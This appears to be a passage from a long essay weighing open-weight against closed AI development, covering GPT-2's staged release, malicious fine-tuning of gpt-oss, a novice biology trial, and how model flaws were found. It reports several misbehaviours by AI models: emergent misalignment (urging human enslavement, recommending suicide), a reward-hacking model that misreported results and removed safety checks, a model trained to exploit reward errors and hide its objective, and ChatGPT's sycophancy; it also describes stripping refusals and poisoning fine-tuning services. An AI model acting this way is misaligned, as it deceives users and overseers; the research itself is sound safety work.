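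Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, divided possible attackers into low-skilled people with few resources, programmers able to build a tool for spam or fake news, and well-funded groups such as those that work for states. They watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they put down to the press coverage. The people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning, and nobody seemed to be writing code to carry out the plans. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not observe skilled criminals or states by watching forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

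GPT-2 could be used for harm, even though no misuse was visible. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples.

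Detection was not good enough to serve as a defence. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such high accuracy is needed because humans write most text. Suppose that 1 article in 100 is machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five of every six flagged articles are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written articles and 10 human-written ones.

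OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full weights in November. By then the delay offered little protection. More than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2, Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, and other developers had released models larger than GPT-2.

The delay is unlikely to explain the quiet outcome, given the evidence from after November, when anyone could download the full GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI kept watching the forums and still found no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts also saw no change in the operations of state-sponsored groups. They thought language models might not justify a serious investment, since nobody had shown that the models wrote much better text than existing methods did, and the models'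 output was hard to control. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth a criminal's time, though the paper adds that significant gains in reliability could change this.

### What critics said of the delay

In February 2019, the digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full GPT-2 model to a few journalists but not to academics. The press then ran headlines about a robot apocalypse, while OpenAI had published only a list of general risks that nobody outside could check. EFF also rejected the company's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which a researcher tells a vendor about a security flaw and waits for the patch before publishing. No patch could protect society against convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF thought waiting would make things worse, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while the public knew little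 about it.

Hugh Zhang's criticism in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) rests on a distinction between destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know it exists. Zhang pointed out that Photoshop had been on sale for thirty years without ruining public trust in photographs, because everyone knew photographs could be faked. He accepted a short delay for a dangerous deceptive technology if the developer committed to a release date, but thought sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easy to get.

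Others supported OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argues that the comparison with Photoshop understates the problem, because fake media was easier to produce than ever and people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

OpenAI later answered part of EFF's complaint by sharing the model with outside researchers and publishing its analysis. The critics were right that GPT-2 was less dangerous than the announcement implied, but they did not show that the delay did much damage, and none pointed to a serious flaw in the model that outsiders would have found sooner with the weights. In the inequality, both F and M seem to have been small.

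### Abuse imagery from open image generators

Open image generators have done much clearer harm. Besides the sexual images of real adults that Narayanan and Kapoor described, people use them to make sexual abuse imagery of children. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for this. People with the weights can fine-tune a model on forbidden material, and no company can block their requests or report them.

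The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body, searches for child sexual abuse material online and assesses reports from the public. In *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), it counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The number of AI videos it found rose far more sharply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse material online*, gives a slightly later count of 3,443 videos, of which 65% fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

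If these counts cover the same material, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600 while videos multiplied. This fits the foundation's analysts' view that people who make this material may have moved from pictures to video as the tools improved. The foundation's annual data page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, suggests that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed. It also cautions that the totals depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The foundation does not record whether people switched to the new tools, so its figures do not show how much of the increase came from open models.

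Despite that gap, open weights have already been misused. Developers' loss of control matters a great deal for abusive images, because the filters they lose would have stopped many users. This case also helps explain why the fears about GPT-2 did not come true. An abusive image is illegal and harmful as soon as someone makes it. A fake news article does harm only if it reaches readers who believe it, and people could already write fake news cheaply. A biological weapon requires materials, equipment and months of skilled work after the model has given advice. A forecast of misuse therefore has to cover those later steps as well as the model's answers.

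### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. By then language models were much more reliable, and criminals and states had reportedly used them for phishing and writing attack code. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI considered this inadequate because an attacker can remove the refusals. They therefore modified the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might and tested the modified versions, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

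They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. The test had three parts:

1. **Removing refusals.** The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not suffer.
2. **Biology.** They trained the model further on biology questions and taught it to use a web browser more effectively.
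3. **Hacking.** They trained it on 264 security puzzles of the kind used in student competitions, and let it use a terminal and a browser.

They then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with leading open-weight models from China. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below the "High" level of its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

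| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
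| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every time | Not compared |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the long-answer test, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Training on hacking hardly helped. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses that training on more security puzzles did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional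 puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably draw attention.

Before release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged from these results that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but would not greatly advance it.

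This forecast was much better than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-2. The researchers specified the attacker, measured the dangerous ability directly and compared it with what people could already get. But they did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models' worst-case abilities and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Other weaknesses in the tests could have led OpenAI's researchers to underestimate the risk from gpt-oss. They used small training sets and simple tools. They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined attacker might try to do. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI also ran the main tests itself while wanting to release the model, though it had help from SecureBio and sought comments from other outside groups.

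Misuse forecasts also depend on the assumed attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang argues that developers should state in advance how much skill, money, time and organisation they assume an attacker has. Otherwise two companies can both test for "misuse" while assuming different attackers. A government laboratory could spend more than the attacker in OpenAI's test. A lone novice could not have done the retraining, but might download a version that somebody else had already modified.

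The forecast doesn't apply to later models either. OpenAI had started treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a month before it released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. The hacking results are already out of date, since the leading models of 2026 are far better at breaking into computers. People are also still using gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads at more than 3 million a month, so any better way of getting dangerous help from it would work on a great many copies.

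### What AI help was worth in a laboratory

A high score on a biology test does not show that a model can help someone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give novices that help. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests and answers. This makes the trial relevant to open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without such filters.

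The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

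The AI group did better on some other measures. Of its members, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Many people with AI thus got further into the work without finishing it.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The data therefore fit a modest benefit best, but they also fit no benefit, a small handicap or a success rate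 two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less confidence than the main result, which they had registered in advance. The 1.42 ratio also can't be multiplied by itself for each further task. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the core tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. Given the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%, roughly one time in four.

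The participants' experience suggests why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

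The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers judged the samples without knowing which group produced them, so a funder's preferences could hardly have affected the count.

The result gives little reason to think that open models as capable as those of mid-2025 would have let many novices make a virus. It does not show what stronger models can do for novices with more AI practice. The trial was also easier in some ways than actually making a virus, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

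The trial's result may not hold for skilled attackers, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its finding does not conflict with the trial's, which concerned different users and an earlier model. The warning about skilled users matters more than the trial when deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that strong, because a well-resourced group would have the expertise to remove the safeguards.

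### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer might be able to publish a useful model that contains little knowledge about weapons. Some developers have tried "unlearning", further training that is supposed to erase that knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. Filtering the training data has held up better, because an attacker must then teach the model the material from scratch.

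O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering biological-threat material out of the training data before they trained a model. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and greatly reduced what the model knew about these threats. To catch most of the dangerous documents, the filter also removed many harmless ones.

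OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. But halving a dataset is a weak form of filtering, because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how thorough it is, and that companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to compare them.

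Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole scientific field, and less well against simple tendencies such as offensive language. It may not work at all for hacking, because attacking a system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it. Filtering also cannot stop a model from looking things up. Access to a browser substantially improved gpt-oss's biology scores, and an attacker can give any open model a browser. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find online or that is useful only when combined from many sources.

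Modular training is a newer idea that aims to confine a dangerous subject to one part of the model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the public version and keep it for approved users. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei mentioned recent work on this by AE Studio and Anthropic as a possible way to make open models safer, but gave no results. A developer would still have to show that the rest of the model had not learned the subject and that an attacker could not easily restore it. Developers could check both with the kind of worst-case tests used on gpt-oss.

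### Whether small attacks would come first

Amodei's fear that AI will speed up biological attacks more than defences depends on how long a defence takes. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that this takes years even when it goes well. Access to the same model might speed up defenders' research, but they would still have to build factories. In Hugh Zhang's terms, this is a destructive technology, one that public awareness does not protect anyone from.

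In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against restricting open weights in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he describes himself as neutral about them and doubts that they can last in the long run. But he expects a warning before any catastrophe, for these reasons:

1. Most bioterrorists are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people who were not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero.
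2. AI will improve gradually. Before it makes an attacker a thousand times more effective, it will make one twice as effective.
3. The first AI-assisted attacks will therefore be small, such as poisoned letters that kill two people instead of one.
4. Governments neglect threats that have not yet materialised but react strongly, often too strongly, once people die. After a small attack they would ban dangerous open models.

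He concludes that campaigners should save their political influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as an AI system that hides its intentions until it is ready to seize power.

The low median offers limited reassurance because it doesn't reflect rare, very deadly attacks. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is zero but the average is 10,000. Alexander does not deny that a mass attack is possible. His argument depends mainly on the third step. The best objection to that step, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack while the gain grows from twofold to a thousandfold.

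Suppose that attempts occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, and that the dangerous interval lasts *T* years. The chance that no attempt occurs is then e^(−rT). With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, that chance is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the warning would probably not come. With four attempts a year, it is e^(−4), or about 2%. Alexander thinks that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would push the chance towards 2%. He also expects that a wave of AI-assisted hacking would alarm governments first. Nobody has good estimates of *r* or *T*, and both depend on models that do not yet exist.

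An attack would also serve as a warning only if people learned that AI had helped. Investigators might never find out if the attacker used an open model on a private computer, because no company would have a record of the conversation. A ban would also come after people had downloaded the weights. It could stop developers from publishing the next, more dangerous model, which is what Alexander's argument requires, but the existing copies would remain, and they might become more dangerous if people fine-tuned them or connected them to better tools.

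Amodei's plan to test models before release makes it possible to act before an attack, but only if the tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. It is getting harder to show convincingly that a model is safe. As James Zhang recounts, Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company had already released the model to the public, with safeguards, through its own service. It warned that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. A developer that wants to publish the weights of such a model would have to decide without knowing whether it is dangerous.

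## Flaws in language models: who found them and with what access

Forecasts of misuse are about models that work as their developers intended. Critics of closed development worry more about models that don't, and they claim that a small staff will find and fix the flaws too slowly. Since early 2025, both outsiders and company staff have found serious flaws in language models, and their published accounts often show who found a flaw, how long it took and how much access they needed.

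### The discovery of emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, a group outside the large AI companies, reported that training a language model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers' main experiment used GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole, and then asked it about other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes one exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model replied that AI should enslave humans and rule the world.

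GPT-4o is a closed model, so the group paid to train it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also repeated the experiment on open-weight models. The effect appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Fortune (2025). In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that April, Evans (2025) added that the newer GPT-4.1 showed the effect more strongly than GPT-4o. He also reported it in models not yet trained on human preferences, which rules out that training as the cause.

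The discovery supports the critics' claim that outsiders find flaws that a developer's staff miss. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for nine months, and OpenAI's researchers credit Betley's group with the finding (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). But the group exposed the flaw in this closed model through a fine-tuning service, without needing its weights. Tests on the open Qwen models then showed that the flaw did not come from anything peculiar to OpenAI's training.

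Fine-tuning access also creates a risk of misuse. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit innocuous-looking wrong answers to a fine-tuning service and produce a misaligned model without triggering the checks for malicious data.

### Explaining the effect

By June 2025, four months after the discovery, outsiders and OpenAI had both made some progress in explaining it. Turner and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, produced the effect in open-weight models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Adjusting a single matrix of a model's weights, in the simplest way that fine-tuning allows, was enough to produce it. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. After this, researchers could study the flaw without much computing power.

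Soligo and colleagues looked for the cause in a similar small model. Their method, which requires access to the weights, was to record the model's internal activity during misaligned and normal answers and subtract the normal average from the misaligned one. Adding the difference to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them behave better.

OpenAI's researchers worked on GPT-4o itself, in four steps:

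1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Many features respond to one recognisable kind of text. This one had about 2.1 million features.
2. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad code or bad advice and asked the original and the copies 44 test questions, which they took from Betley's group. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
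3. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original model and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned copies. Ten features turned out to control the bad behaviour most strongly.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten. The most powerful feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm.

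Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the villainous ones, because a villain is more likely to write bad code, and the model picks up their other habits too. The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car repair. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o included robbing a bank in its suggestions when asked for quick ways to make money.

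Fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misaligned answers to about 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level. The researchers also found that the toxic-persona feature gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the ordinary tests still detected no misaligned answers.

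| Step | Date | Who | Access they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | February 2025 | Betley's group, outside OpenAI | OpenAI's fine-tuning service; weights of Qwen models |
| Reproduction in small models; an internal direction that controls the effect | June 2025 | Turner's and Soligo's groups, outside OpenAI | Weights of small open models |
| Explanation and repair in GPT-4o | June 2025 | Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI | Weights, training data and unreleased versions |

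Once both sides knew about the flaw, the outsiders worked about as fast as OpenAI, but OpenAI could run tests that they could not. It had a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training did not explain the effect. It also had a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for good results. That model never gave a misaligned answer on the main test, but on other tests it was more likely than an honest version to report results it could not have obtained and to remove safety checks. Developers train their products by similar methods, so this experiment is closer to how a flaw could arise by accident than Betley's, which used deliberately bad data.

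OpenAI's researchers also came across a flaw that nobody outside could have found, in the version of GPT-4o without safety training that the company used for internal evaluations. When they asked this model the 44 questions before any further training, 7% of its answers were misaligned. In about half of those, it recommended suicide to someone who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. OpenAI had not known about this behaviour until its staff followed up an outside discovery with questions that outsiders had written.

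Later work suggests the explanation also holds for models other than GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared several models before and after bad fine-tuning, which made them give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In all of them, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became stronger, while features linked to refusal and empathy became weaker. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), published a year after the discovery, proposes preventing the effect by blocking such features during fine-tuning. Other researchers could check and build on OpenAI's findings because OpenAI published them. A company that kept its model and findings secret would not have had that help.

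Wang and colleagues caution that their case was easy because they knew what bad behaviour to look for, it appeared often, and they could compare the model just before and after a short period of training. The task is harder for a developer who does not know what, if anything, is wrong.

### A hidden objective that Anthropic planted

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers deliberately gave a model a flaw, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing what it was.

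The flaw concerned the reward model, a second AI that scores a language model's answers during training. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly. Finally, the group trained it to hide why it behaved this way. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list nearly all of the errors.

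Three of the four teams succeeded.

| Team | Access | How the team found the cause | Hours of work, all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature led to the made-up documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Trick prompts and internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Trick prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
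| 4 | Requests to the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, had roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. It noticed some odd behaviour but identified less than 15% of the exploited errors and never found their common cause. This is evidence that an outside auditor who can only send requests may miss a flaw that insiders find in a day or two.

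The experiment suggests that outsiders need the training data more than the weights. The third team had the weights but never used them. It questioned the model much as a customer would, noticed that some answers mentioned reward models, and planned to search the data for that phrase. A parallel search for two invented names then turned up one of the documents. Anthropic also concluded that access to the training data was crucial. No team had the weights without the data, so the experiment did not test the kind of access that most open-weight releases provide.

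Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and Anthropic advises against drawing any from their relative performance. The teams differed in membership as well as access. The planted documents also made the task artificial, since a flaw in a real model may not come from one small set of texts that explain it.

In December 2025, nine months after the original experiment, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the flawed model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. They found that questioning the model was even less useful than in the original (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). An automated interrogator almost never got the model to reveal its objective, even when the researchers told the interrogator what the objective was. But a sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model had a feature that became active whenever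 the flawed model exploited one of the errors. The researchers did not run another contest between teams, so they could not tell whether auditors would have recognised this feature as a clue.

That feature is some evidence that open weights help even without the training data. Anyone could have found it, since both the Llama model and the autoencoder were public. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who found it would not have known at once what it meant.

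The experiment partly supports the critics of closed development. An auditor with deep access does much better than one without, but a closed developer could give an outside auditor the weights and the data under contract. The three successful teams relied on the data, which publishing the weights alone would not have provided.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

The flaw that affected the most people was much easier to see. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they wrote, a fault researchers call sycophancy. People reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

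OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published a few days later, explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company weighed these doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

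The cause lay in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked useful separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Users quickly noticed the flattery that the tests had missed. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

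This episode partly supports each side. A small staff with full access missed a serious flaw that a much larger group found. But that group needed only a chat window, so publishing the weights would not have made the discovery faster. The repair supports closed development, because OpenAI replaced the model for all its users within five days of the first release. If it had published the weights, people who enjoyed the flattery could have kept the faulty version.

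The staff's failure also had causes besides a shortage of people or knowledge. Researchers outside OpenAI had published work on sycophancy in 2023, including a training method to reduce it, and OpenAI's own rules for its models discourage it. The day before the company withdrew the update, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model that so clearly departed from those rules. More reviewers would have helped only if the company had been more willing to act on their doubts than it was to act on its own testers' doubts. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when its metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

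Closed development limited what outsiders could learn about the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden system prompt before and after the repair, and compared the two versions for clues. He could not have learned about the changes to the reward signals this way. The public knows about those changes because OpenAI chose to describe them.

Millions of people found the flaw quickly because OpenAI had already exposed them to it. This is weak evidence that flaws would be found as quickly in models that only a company's staff use.

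### AI systems that do safety research

Companies can now assign much of their research work to AI. This weakens the assumption, made in the case against closed development, that a company's research staff is small. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well AI does this work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

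For each failure, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of the published research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Each researcher then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, had another program score it, shared the result with the other four and started again.

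A method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. If a model gives acceptable answers to 40% of a test's questions before training and 55% afterwards, the method has gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, a score of 25%. Each failure had three to five such tests. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

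For all ten failures, the best method also reduced the problem on a further test that the AI researchers had never seen, but the improvement was often far from complete. When Chen and colleagues used sycophancy to test which parts of their system mattered, the full system achieved 23% to 29% of the possible improvement.

To compare this with human work, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AI systems took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For three of the failures, no human idea improved the safety score without reducing the model's general abilities.

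The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without being able to test or revise them, while the AI systems learned from each result. There were also about four human ideas for each failure and roughly 150 AI methods. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the best would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. In that division, people design the tests, AI systems find promising methods, and people refine them. They add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better than the 28 participants.

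Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the training hardware. One person who used the full eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that was possible only inside the company. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's safety score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The score covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that the two versions were about equally safe overall. Still, the result suggests that a closed laboratory can repair known faults in its own unreleased models quickly and with little human labour.

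The AI researchers improved scores on tests that people had already written, which is different from finding faults. Nobody had a test for emergent misalignment before Betley's group discovered it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it needed one. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first problem their method leaves open, because the AI researchers need a test score to improve. Chen's group proposes training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, but has not yet done so.

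*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such work could do harm even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Much safety research requires judgements that are hard to check, such as whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. AI systems might make systematic errors in these judgements that human supervisors miss. The company would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with clear scores, and they accept that their results may not extend to tasks without them.

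AI systems that do research may also think too much alike if they all run on the same model. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one basic approach, from a 2023 paper, and on power-seeking, 95% used another. This did not hurt their scores, and the variety of their ideas had no clear relation to their success. But variety may matter more when looking for a flaw that nobody has described. A closed laboratory that runs a thousand copies of one model gains a lot of labour but perhaps few new points of view.

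Outsiders can also use AI systems as researchers, since Chen and colleagues published their code and tests and anyone can pay to use Claude Opus 4.8. The AI researchers also relied on open science. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran this comparison only once. Insiders still have an advantage because they can use stronger models before anyone else and work directly on the models they intend to release.

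### What small open models can reveal

Nobody appears to have published a count of how much safety research depends on open weights, so claims that it would collapse without them, or be barely affected, have no firm basis. Closed developers' choices give some indication. Anthropic has its own models, but the main experiments by Chen and colleagues used small models whose weights Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI had published. Open models let other researchers repeat such work exactly, and they remain available, while a company can retire a closed model from its service.

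Some research requires more than a model's weights. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that outsiders also need the training data and code. Without them, for example, researchers cannot trace a model's cultural assumptions to the texts it learned from. Landay wants universities to build leading models in the open, which would benefit institutions like his own. Anthropic's planted flaw supports his point about data, since the teams that identified it found the answer in the training data.

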